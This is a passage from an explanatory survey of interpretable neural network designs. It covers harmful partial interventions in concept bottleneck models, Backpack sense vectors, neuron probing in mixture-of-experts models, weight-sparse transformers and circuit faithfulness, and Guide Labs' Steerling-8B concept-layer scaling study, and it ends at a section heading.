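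Some of the similarity in weights follows from the training method. Both heads learned to predict species from true concepts, so they should give those concepts similar weights. As Espinosa Zarlenga points out, training with L_int becomes independent training as the weight on L_int grows without limit. Researchers could find out how many answers depend on the unlabelled units by replacing those units' values with constants, as Debot and Marra did for other models.

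The experiment supports a narrower claim, that this leaky model scores no lower on the usual measures of interpretability, but that could equally be a weakness of the measures. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that any explanation is partial when the concept list is incomplete, so users may as well have the more accurate model. But when a hard bottleneck with a linear head makes a mistake, its concepts and weights account for the whole prediction, whereas in the hybrid they account for an unknown share of it.

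### Harm from partial corrections

The reply came in October 2026, and Espinosa Zarlenga was one of its authors. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the increase in the model's average loss after someone corrects a set S of concepts:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

Here R_S is the average loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the loss without any. Corrections are harmful if η(S) is above zero. This is called endpoint harm when every listed concept has been corrected and partial harm when only some have. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few users will check hundreds of concepts.

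#### A small example of large harm

Verghese and colleagues prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. To illustrate their construction, suppose a disease score is Y = C + 10U, where C is 1 if a patient has a bone spur and U is 1 if the patient has lost cartilage. Each is present in half of patients, independently of the other, and only the bone spur is on the concept list. The model's bone spur prediction Ĉ is wrong for 1% of patients.

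One unlabelled unit, Z, is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ. The head can therefore work out U from Ĉ and Z together. Now take a patient with a bone spur and no cartilage loss, whose true score is 1, and suppose the model has missed the bone spur:

| | Bone spur value | Z | Cartilage loss, as decoded by the head | Predicted score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
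| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The doctor entered the correct value, but this made the prediction far worse. Z still encodes how cartilage loss relates to the old, wrong value, so the head now decodes cartilage loss incorrectly. Averaged over all patients, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and Z provides 0.92 of the 1 bit that the input contains about the answer, given the true bone spur value. Making concept errors rarer brings this closer to 1 bit, and increasing U's weight can make the harm arbitrarily large.

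The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that L_int fails. In this example, training with L_int would favour a unit that stored U directly, because that unit would give the same error before corrections and no error after them. Espinosa Zarlenga had also conceded in June that no property of the representations can by itself guarantee a good response, because the response depends on the head too.

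#### Eighty sets of bird concepts

L_int penalises errors only after someone has corrected every concept. To test what happens before that point, Verghese and colleagues selected 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 bird attributes. For each set they trained three hybrid models, each with 32 unlabelled units: one without an intervention loss, one with L_int, and one with L_int and a new penalty. They then corrected the 50 concepts in 512 random orders.

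Without an intervention loss, correcting every concept raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, L_int, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still included at least one step at which the model did worse than with no corrections.

The new penalty targets each step on the way:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S) ].

During training, the method picks a random set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i. If also correcting i raises the loss ℓ, the increase counts as a penalty, L_mono. The penalty adjusts the head and the unlabelled units but not the concept predictions, because adjusting those could make them less accurate. With L_mono added, the share of correction orders that passed through a harmful state fell to 51.4%.

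These percentages measure how common harm was, not how serious it was. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth. The largest increase they found on the way to full correction averaged 0.0054 with L_int and 0.0004 with both losses. An increase of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.800 to about 0.796. But the loss is averaged over all the test photographs, so a small increase could hide large errors on a few birds.

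Random orders may also make the problem look more common than it would be for real users. Correcting attributes one at a time can produce impossible combinations, for example when a user has marked a bird's wings as "not red" but has not yet entered their colour. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that these states could cause some harm, and that real users would follow a strategy.

Corrections did more harm when the concept set left more about the species unexplained. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head then depends more on the relationship between the concept units and the unlabelled units, which a correction breaks by changing only the concept units. The intervention losses had little effect on species accuracy, which stayed near 78%. Concept predictions got slightly worse, with the mean squared error rising from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int and to 0.146 with both losses.

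#### Updating the unlabelled units

Another remedy is to change the unlabelled units along with the concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that predicts a joint bell-curve distribution over the logits of both kinds of unit, including how they vary together for a given photograph. When a person corrects concept logit z_c, the expected value of an unlabelled logit z_r shifts by

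Cov(z_r, z_c) / Var(z_c) × (corrected z_c − predicted z_c).

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, a correction that raises the concept logit from −1 to 3 also raises the unlabelled logit by 2. In the bone spur example, this kind of update could flip Z along with Ĉ and prevent the damage.

With 22 bird concepts and 20 unlabelled units, the model identified the species correctly 68% of the time before corrections and more than 90% of the time after full correction. But the updates weren't enough by themselves. In a version with 500 unlabelled units and no intervention loss, correcting concepts barely changed species accuracy, although the concept values improved about as much as in the other versions. Adding the intervention loss made corrections improve species accuracy again. The model still uses the 5th and 95th percentiles to enter corrections, so the objection of Almudévar and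 colleagues applies to it.

#### What each side accepts

The October paper narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Its authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, who also worked on the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. They agree that a model with an incomplete concept list needs some leakage to be accurate, and that this leakage can be benign. They also agree that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that leakage is benign, and that researchers should test partial corrections as well as the fully corrected model.

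The dispute over purity is unresolved. Almudévar and colleagues want a correction to change only one concept, even if this lowers accuracy. Verghese and colleagues ask only that corrections don't increase the loss. A model can meet that requirement even if its units still carry other information.

### Why a good response doesn't prove purity

Researchers sometimes treat successful corrections as evidence that a model is free of leakage. Galliamov and colleagues found that the accuracy of their penalised models rose steadily as they corrected more groups of bird concepts, and took this as a sign of minimal leakage.

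Successful corrections don't show that a concept unit is pure, because a correction replaces the unit's value and removes any other information it carried. Purity depends on what the encoder puts in the unit when nobody intervenes, but the test measures how the head responds to the entered value. In an independently trained soft model, for example, the head learned from zeros and ones, so it responds well when people enter those values. The encoder can still leak information through small differences in its outputs, as in the digit-parity experiments.

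The opaque network trained with L_int is a stronger counterexample, because corrections raised its accuracy even though it had no concept loss and no bottleneck. Researchers can therefore train a network to improve with corrections without making its ordinary predictions depend only on named concepts.

The choice of correction can also make the test too easy. The model in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image in words and then classifies the description. For images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to the description. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, which they presented as evidence of faithfulness. But they used the right answer to choose the concept, so the added words were a strong hint. The gain shows that the classifier responds to the hint, but gives little information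 about how it used the original description.

To learn what a concept unit responds to, researchers have to change the input instead of the unit. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked the parts of a bird that several concepts describe. The logits of some of those concepts went up instead of down, and two of the four displayed concept predictions became wrong, but the model still named the right species. The species prediction evidently used information that the displayed concepts didn't explain. Correcting the concept units would not have revealed this, though one example can't show how common it is.

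## Probing language models: sense vectors, experts and sparse weights

Researchers name sense vectors, experts and neurons only after training, so they first have to find out whether a part has one nameable job, and whether it comes closer to that than the parts of an ordinary Transformer do.

### What the sense vectors of a Backpack encode

In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters and an ordinary Transformer with 124 million on web text. The ordinary Transformer is the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the Transformer that computes the Backpack's context weights.

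| Test | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Predicting a word from distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
| English grammar | 76.3% | 81.9% |

(Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely word pieces the model is choosing between.)

The Backpack took about 1.4 times as long to run as the Transformer. Hewitt and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size and left open whether larger Backpacks would match larger Transformers.

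Many senses had a consistent role across words, although nothing in the training loss requires sense 3 of one word to resemble sense 3 of another. Sense 3 favoured words that often come next, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Sense 7 linked names to their associations, such as "Apple" to "macOS" and "Siri", and sense 12 linked words to related ones, such as "tasty" to "delicious". Sense 14 of a verb favoured its typical objects, such as "bridges" and "wall" for "build". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the roles are consistent because one small network computes the sense vectors of all words.

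Similarities between sense vectors also correlate with human ratings of how similar two words are. On a standard set of word pairs, the correlation was 0.52 for sense 12, compared with 0.48 for the word vectors of the 124-million-parameter Transformer and 0.49 for those of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On verbs, it was 0.50 for sense 14 and about 0.37 for the two Transformers. This is good evidence that the senses capture word meaning, but weaker evidence about how the two architectures compare as a whole, because most of a Transformer's computation happens in the layers after its word vectors.

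### Senses that stayed mixed

A sense's number isn't a reliable label for what it encodes. For many professions, sense 10 encodes a gender stereotype, but for "science" its top words are forms of "settle". Some individual vectors also mix different meanings. Sense 9 of "science" raises the scores of "religion", but also of "hydra" and the word piece "nec". Sense 10 of "developer" strongly lowers "She" and "herself", but it lowers "corruption" and "HR" almost as much, so turning it down to reduce gender bias also changes the predictions for those two words.

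Hewitt and colleagues chose the examples and names themselves, and did not estimate how many of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors have a single nameable role. They warn that a list of top words shows only a small part of what a sense does, because every sense changes the score of every word piece in the vocabulary.

Another of their experiments suggests that mixing is common. They trained smaller Backpacks with different numbers of senses per word, and perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. If 16 vectors were enough to separate all the ways a word affects later text, adding 48 more should have helped very little. Some of the gain may come from model size, since the 64-sense model had about a quarter more parameters.

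### Editing senses

To steer a Backpack towards a topic such as sports, Hewitt and colleagues found the sense vectors that most raise the probability of the topic's words and gave them more weight during text generation. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text was on topic. They compared this steering method with PPLM, a slower method that steers an ordinary Transformer by adjusting its internal values. The quality score measures how closely the generated text resembles human writing, and its maximum is 1.

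| Model and strength of steering | Text on topic | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, none | 7% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, medium | 24% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strong | 35% | 0.83 |
| Transformer, none | 7% | 0.95 |
| Transformer, medium | 24% | 0.81 |
| Transformer, strong | 38% | 0.41 |

For the same amount of control, the Backpack's text deteriorated much less.

To measure gender bias, Hewitt and colleagues used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. The Transformer averaged 7.0 and the Backpack 4.3, a difference they could not explain. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero lowered the Backpack's ratio to 2.9, and reducing that sense by the best amount for each profession lowered it to 2.2. In the Transformer, removing the "she"-to-"he" direction from the profession's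 word vector lowered the ratio only to 6.7.

Sense 10 was therefore one editable source of the bias, but removing it still left a ratio of 2.9, so the rest of the model also favoured one pronoun. The prompts were also simple, with a single profession in each.

### How much the context weights decide

Even after someone sets a sense vector to zero, the model may produce the same effect another way. Hewitt and colleagues point out that if a text supplies enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex weighting network could use them as arbitrary building blocks. The representation in their largest Backpack has 768 dimensions, so a text of 48 word pieces, with 16 senses each, supplies as many vectors as there are dimensions. The weights can't be negative, which restricts the combinations somewhat. But the closer a model came to this extreme, the less the top words of its senses would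 help explain its predictions. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but add that "we believe no architecture is."

To test how much the weights affect the predictions, one could replace them with each word's average weights and measure how much worse the predictions become. Some related evidence comes from Chinese, where most words consist of several characters. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, trained a Backpack with 134 million parameters that treats each character as a separate unit. They examined how the weight on each sense was divided among the characters of a word, and found that the proportions varied by no more than 20% in over 90% of cases. The weighting network thus combines characters into words in a fairly fixed way, though it can still raise or lower the weight of the whole word depending on context.

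The Chinese model predicted text slightly less well than a Transformer with 104 million parameters (perplexity 9.2 versus 8.9), and its training was less stable. Its senses were again specialised but partly mixed. Sense 10 completed two-character words, and sense 12 of the character for "sky" or "day" favoured "early" and "night". But sense 12 of the character for "enter" favoured "step" along with "blanket" and "eddy". Sun and Hewitt also reduced gender bias by editing particular senses. This extends the result to another language, but it isn't an independent check because Hewitt also led the English study.

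### One neuron or many in mixtures of experts

Backpacks remained small research models, but mixtures of experts are now the usual design for large language models. Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in toy mixtures than in dense networks. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a paper from the University of Hamburg, looks for the same difference in six real mixtures and six dense models.

They used probes that could read only k neurons, with k between 1 and 64. For a concept such as "this word piece is part of a fraction in a formula", they picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the concept, then trained a linear classifier on those neurons. They did this for 58 concepts from grammar, mathematical typesetting, program code and ordinary text.

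A probe that uses one neuron (k = 1) does nearly as well as one that uses 64 if the concept has a neuron of its own, but much worse if the model spreads the concept over, say, 20 neurons that also respond to other features. A small gap between the two probes therefore suggests less superposition. In the experts, one neuron was often almost enough, while dense models with a similar number of active parameters had a much larger gap.

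The total number of parameters doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE, a mixture that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each word piece, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

### Other reasons for a small gap

The probe's score may partly reflect the router's choices rather than the expert's neurons. The researchers tested each expert only on the word pieces that the router sent to it. They balanced the examples before this filtering, but the filtered set can be very unbalanced. If 95% of the examples that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of "yes" answers that are right.) On a balanced set, the same probe would get 0.67. The small gap would then show that the router recognises the concept, but it would not be evidence about the neurons.

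Selection also favours the mixtures, because for each concept and each k the researchers kept the best layer or, in mixtures, the best expert in any layer. A dense model such as OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 candidates. Qwen3 sends each word piece to 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so an average expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 examples for a concept, with about 80 of those used for testing. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will be partly due to luck.

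The researchers also report that the gap between experts and dense models grows as routing becomes sparser. Mixtral, which uses two of the eight experts in each layer, had neurons that were less clean than Qwen3's. But Mixtral also has only 256 experts in total and sends each a quarter of the examples, so selection and filtering should produce a trend in the same direction. A fairer test would use the same filtered examples for the dense model and select from as many groups of its neurons.

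Even a perfect one-neuron probe shows only that one neuron predicts the concept. That neuron may also respond to other concepts, which would make it polysemantic. The results are consistent with less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, but these other explanations make it hard to say how large the difference is.

### Whole experts as readable units

The Hamburg researchers then tried to describe entire experts. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it changed the model's representation most. A language model wrote a one-sentence label based on 20 of these passages. Another language model then tried to use the label to distinguish 10 further passages for that expert from 10 passages for other experts in the same layer. Across hundreds of experts in three models, most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

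The labels describe narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in mathematical typesetting, another continues chemical names, and a third handles the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology or in single word pieces.

These labels cover only a small part of what an expert does. The passages came from a sample of 2 million word pieces, of which an OLMoE expert processes an eighth on average, or about 250,000. The label and its test depend on only the 40 passages with the strongest effect. Lasy and colleagues found that experts cover many unrelated narrow topics, and both findings can be true if one topic dominates an expert's strongest responses. One of the failed labels looks like such a case. It described the expert as completing abbreviations, because "i.e." made up 11 of the 20 passages,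 but the expert also continued "j" to "jungle" and completed file paths.

To test whether experts do what their labels describe, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, "the elephant in the" should activate an expert on set phrases, which should then make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80% of the time. The second result is more informative, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per word piece, so any active expert that helps at all is likely to be in the top eight.

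Another measurement is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they interpret this as specialisation in narrow tasks. But finer clusters tend to raise this measure for any expert, because differences between words in the same broad cluster no longer cancel out.

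### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed an ordinary Transformer specifically to make its neurons easier to read. They replaced the usual function that each neuron applies to its input with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Strong neurons suppress weak ones. With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong neuron keeps nearly all of its value. The input (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A feature that the network spreads thinly over several neurons therefore loses most of its strength, which should encourage training to give each feature a neuron of its own.

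This made neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then normalised the new function's output by subtracting the layer's average value and dividing by the standard deviation. Performance recovered completely in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

Elhage and colleagues now believe that part of the recovery came from superposition that survived in the small values. Normalisation turns the two lists above into (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The first list is about seven times as long as the second before this step, but they are equally long afterwards. A network can therefore keep a spread-out feature at low strength, and normalisation will enlarge it for later layers. They report both theoretical and experimental evidence that this happens. People who inspect the neurons look at the values before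 normalisation, where such features are easy to miss. Similarly, the "red wing" unit encoded beak length in its decimals, and later layers used differences that looked negligible to a reader.

Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages in which it was most active, without knowing which model it came from. They marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activity. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose from 33% to 42%. Evaluators examined 60 neurons from each model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

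Adding only the normalisation to a 16-layer model produced about half of the improvement, so the new function can't account for all of it.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron's strongest activations show whether it has one meaning when it is very active, but the researchers found that this was a poor guide to its weaker activity, especially in a design that aims for clean strong activations. The labels for whole experts have the same weakness.

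### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons. They trained small Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard to spread a concept across many neurons.

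They then used a search procedure to look for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of internal parts that could still meet a target loss on the task when all other parts were fixed at their average values. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had nine connections. One neuron was active at any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determined the predicted mark.

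The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a better test because it led to a prediction about new inputs. The circuit estimated nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

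Training did not fully separate concepts. In the more complex circuits, a concept was often spread across several parts that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Some parts of the quotation mark circuit also responded to other things elsewhere in the training data.

#### What the sparsity costs

In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight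 sparsity*, says the researchers accept the downside of having to train special models in exchange for very clean circuits.

#### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit is useful only if the whole model works the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three English tasks and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on the third. Drori then ran the search procedure on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate, while a sensible version with "he" and "she" needed about 10 parts. So the procedure can evidently build a circuit for a task the model never learned.

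Another task had sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every example used to find the circuits, the two people were of opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model was right on 81% of such sentences. Many of the circuits failed on nearly all of them, so they must have relied on a rule that the model did not follow.

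Normalisation also contributes to the problem. With most of the network switched off, the remaining signals are weak, and the final normalisation step enlarges them until they determine the answer. When Drori held the normalisation scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. Drori blames these failures on the search procedure rather than on sparse training, but the reported advantage of sparse models depends on circuits that the procedure found. It is not yet known whether the advantage would be as large with a more faithful procedure.

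### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 rules for where the weight matters. A rule might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

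A rule passed the test if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test required a weight to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
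| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights.)

Drori's two models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one kept about 2% of its weights, or about 200 for every 10,000 in the ordinary model. Of those 200, 19 would pass and 181 would not. Of the 10,000 in the ordinary model, about 150 would pass and 9,850 would not. The sparse model would therefore have far fewer unexplained weights in total, although they would still make up most of its weights.

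Part of the gap probably comes from effect size. Ordinary models spread their computation over so many weights that hardly any single weight has much effect, and random variation between texts can hide a small effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Most of them test for a particular word piece or its immediate neighbour, so a weight that responded to something more abstract would fail. The percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

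These explanations can be more specific than a neuron's label. One neuron in the code model responded to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate rules, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" was accurate but covered several different functions.

### Ordinary models are sparser than they looked

Claims about readable designs depend on how hard ordinary models are to interpret, and a better method of analysis can make them look easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which was not designed to be readable. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does", and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the right form.

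Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's values as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Many researchers had assumed they would need such a network to find small circuits. Earlier comparisons had measured the output of each block, where the network has already mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance removed the remaining difference in size.

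This doesn't cancel the advantage of weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues had measured individual neurons in their ordinary models, but still found circuits 16 times larger than in the sparse ones. A small circuit also doesn't mean that its neurons are monosemantic, since each of the 200 may have other functions in other sentences. A commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons might also have found unfaithful circuits. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated importance rather than searching for the combination with the lowest loss. Drori expects ranking methods to be more faithful, but hasn't tested them.

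### Similarity between readable and ordinary networks

To measure directly whether two networks represent text in the same way, researchers would give both the same passages and check whether passages that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. Counting interpretable neurons or weights doesn't show this. The evidence for the language models here is less direct.

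Gao and colleagues found that sparse and ordinary models mostly had difficulty with the same word pieces. Both kinds of model also make the same mistake on long lists, which suggests, more specifically, that both estimate nesting depth by averaging. But different mechanisms can lead to the same mistake, and this evidence comes from only one task.

They also trained sparse models to match an existing ordinary model layer by layer, using small translators called bridges to convert one model's internal values into the other's. In one test, they took text with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse unit for the type of mark to "single", and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a unit for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

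The ordinary model must therefore hold at least some of the same information in a form that a simple translator can extract. However, the sparse model and the bridges were trained to match the ordinary model, so the result can't show how similar the two models would be if trained separately.

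## Scaling studies: language models with a built-in concept layer

An alternative that takes less compute than weight-sparse Transformers is to add a layer of named concepts just before the output of an ordinary Transformer. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, did this in Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion word pieces. The company's August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, compares Steerling with smaller models of the same design. Guide Labs, which was evaluating its own product with measures it had chosen, concluded that the concept layer has little downside and that representations become less entangled as models grow.

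### Naming 33,732 concepts

Nobody could annotate a trillion words by hand, so Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages. Software grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, and the language model named each group. After merging near-duplicates and adding some labels for tone and similar properties, the company had 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then assigned these concepts to each passage of the training text.

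Guide Labs asked nine annotators to check a sample of 100 concepts. They saw only the words most typical of each concept's passages, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second round, annotators rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. The names therefore suit the passages fairly well, but this check can't show whether Steerling's internal parts match the names.

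### One output score in three parts

At each position in the text, the Transformer's last layer produces a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model computes the score of word piece y by multiplying h by a learned vector W_y. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each known concept has a vector and a detector, which estimates from h how strongly the concept is present, between 0 and 1. The first part, k̂, is the sum of the known concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its detector's estimate. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 "discovered" concepts that have no labels during training. The residual ε is whatever remains of h. Because the score is linear in h, it splits in the same way:

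h·W_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the vector for the word "goal" is (2, 1), so its score is 8. There is one known concept, "football", with the vector (2, 0), and one discovered concept, with the vector (1, 1) and a strength of 0.8. The table shows the split for two different estimates from the football detector:

| Part | Vector if football = 0.9 | Adds to "goal" | Vector if football = 0.4 | Adds to "goal" |
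|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 |
| Discovered concept | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| Residual | (0.4, 1.2) | 2.0 | (1.4, 1.2) | 4.0 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

The concepts and the residual always add up to the hidden state, because the residual makes up for any error in the detector. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) condenses Steerling into about 30 lines of code, where one line subtracts the concepts from the hidden state and the next adds them back. The output layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without the concept layer. The split would be exact even if the detectors gave random numbers, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts mean anything. Guide Labs randomly switched off part of the residual during training to keep the model from relying on it too much.

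Exact addition shows how much a concept contributed to a score, but the concept may contain information that its label doesn't describe. Guide Labs acknowledges this and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but the label "sports" would describe only part of what produced it.

As in a Backpack, the exact sum covers only the last step, after 32 ordinary Transformer layers have processed the text. If someone asks the model for 17 × 23, the concept layer might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the score of "391", but not how the model multiplied the numbers. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

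Discovered concepts get their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the words that each vector promotes most, as Hewitt and colleagues did with sense vectors. It reports concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model given the top words and names rated both groups about equally crisp.

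### The scaling study

Guide Labs trained autoregressive models, which predict the next word piece, and diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in hidden word pieces a block of 64 at a time. It trained both kinds with and without the concept layer. The small concept models used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range, and Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. The company says its results cover three orders of magnitude for both kinds, but the only model beyond the 31-fold range is Steerling, a diffusion model.

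It used four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss is the detectors' average error in recognising which known concepts are present in new passages.
- Independence loss measures how strongly the known part k̂ and the discovered part û vary together.
- Concept contribution is the share of an output score that comes from known and discovered concepts rather than the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the "goal" example with football at 0.9, it is 6/8, or 0.75.
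- Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name matches the words its vector favours most.

All four improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models to forecast Steerling's results, first from the total computation alone and then from model size and amount of training text separately:

| Measure | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and text | Steerling | Steerling after instruction tuning |
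|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

(Instruction tuning is further training on questions and answers.)

Steerling's rounded concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence that its detectors work, because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In Guide Labs' test of the network that assigns the labels, each passage received about eight of the 33,732 concepts. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002. However, the fall in concept loss across the smaller models does suggest that detection improved.

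By Guide Labs' measure, the residual contributed about 12% of Steerling's output scores before instruction tuning and about 11% after. These figures can understate the residual's influence because the measure ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' measured contribution is 10/11, or 91%, even though they cancel out and the final score of 1 comes from the residual. The measure also counts known and discovered concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a score comes from the concepts that had labels during training.

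Alignment is the most informative of the four measures, because nothing in the small models' training directly rewarded it. It improved mainly with the amount of training text, whereas concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size. However, alignment tests only which words a concept favours. The "sports" concept that also responded to gender could still favour "match" and "team" and get a rating of 5. The study did not test purity, because none of the four measures checks whether a detector responds to anything beyond its label.

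### The cost in capability

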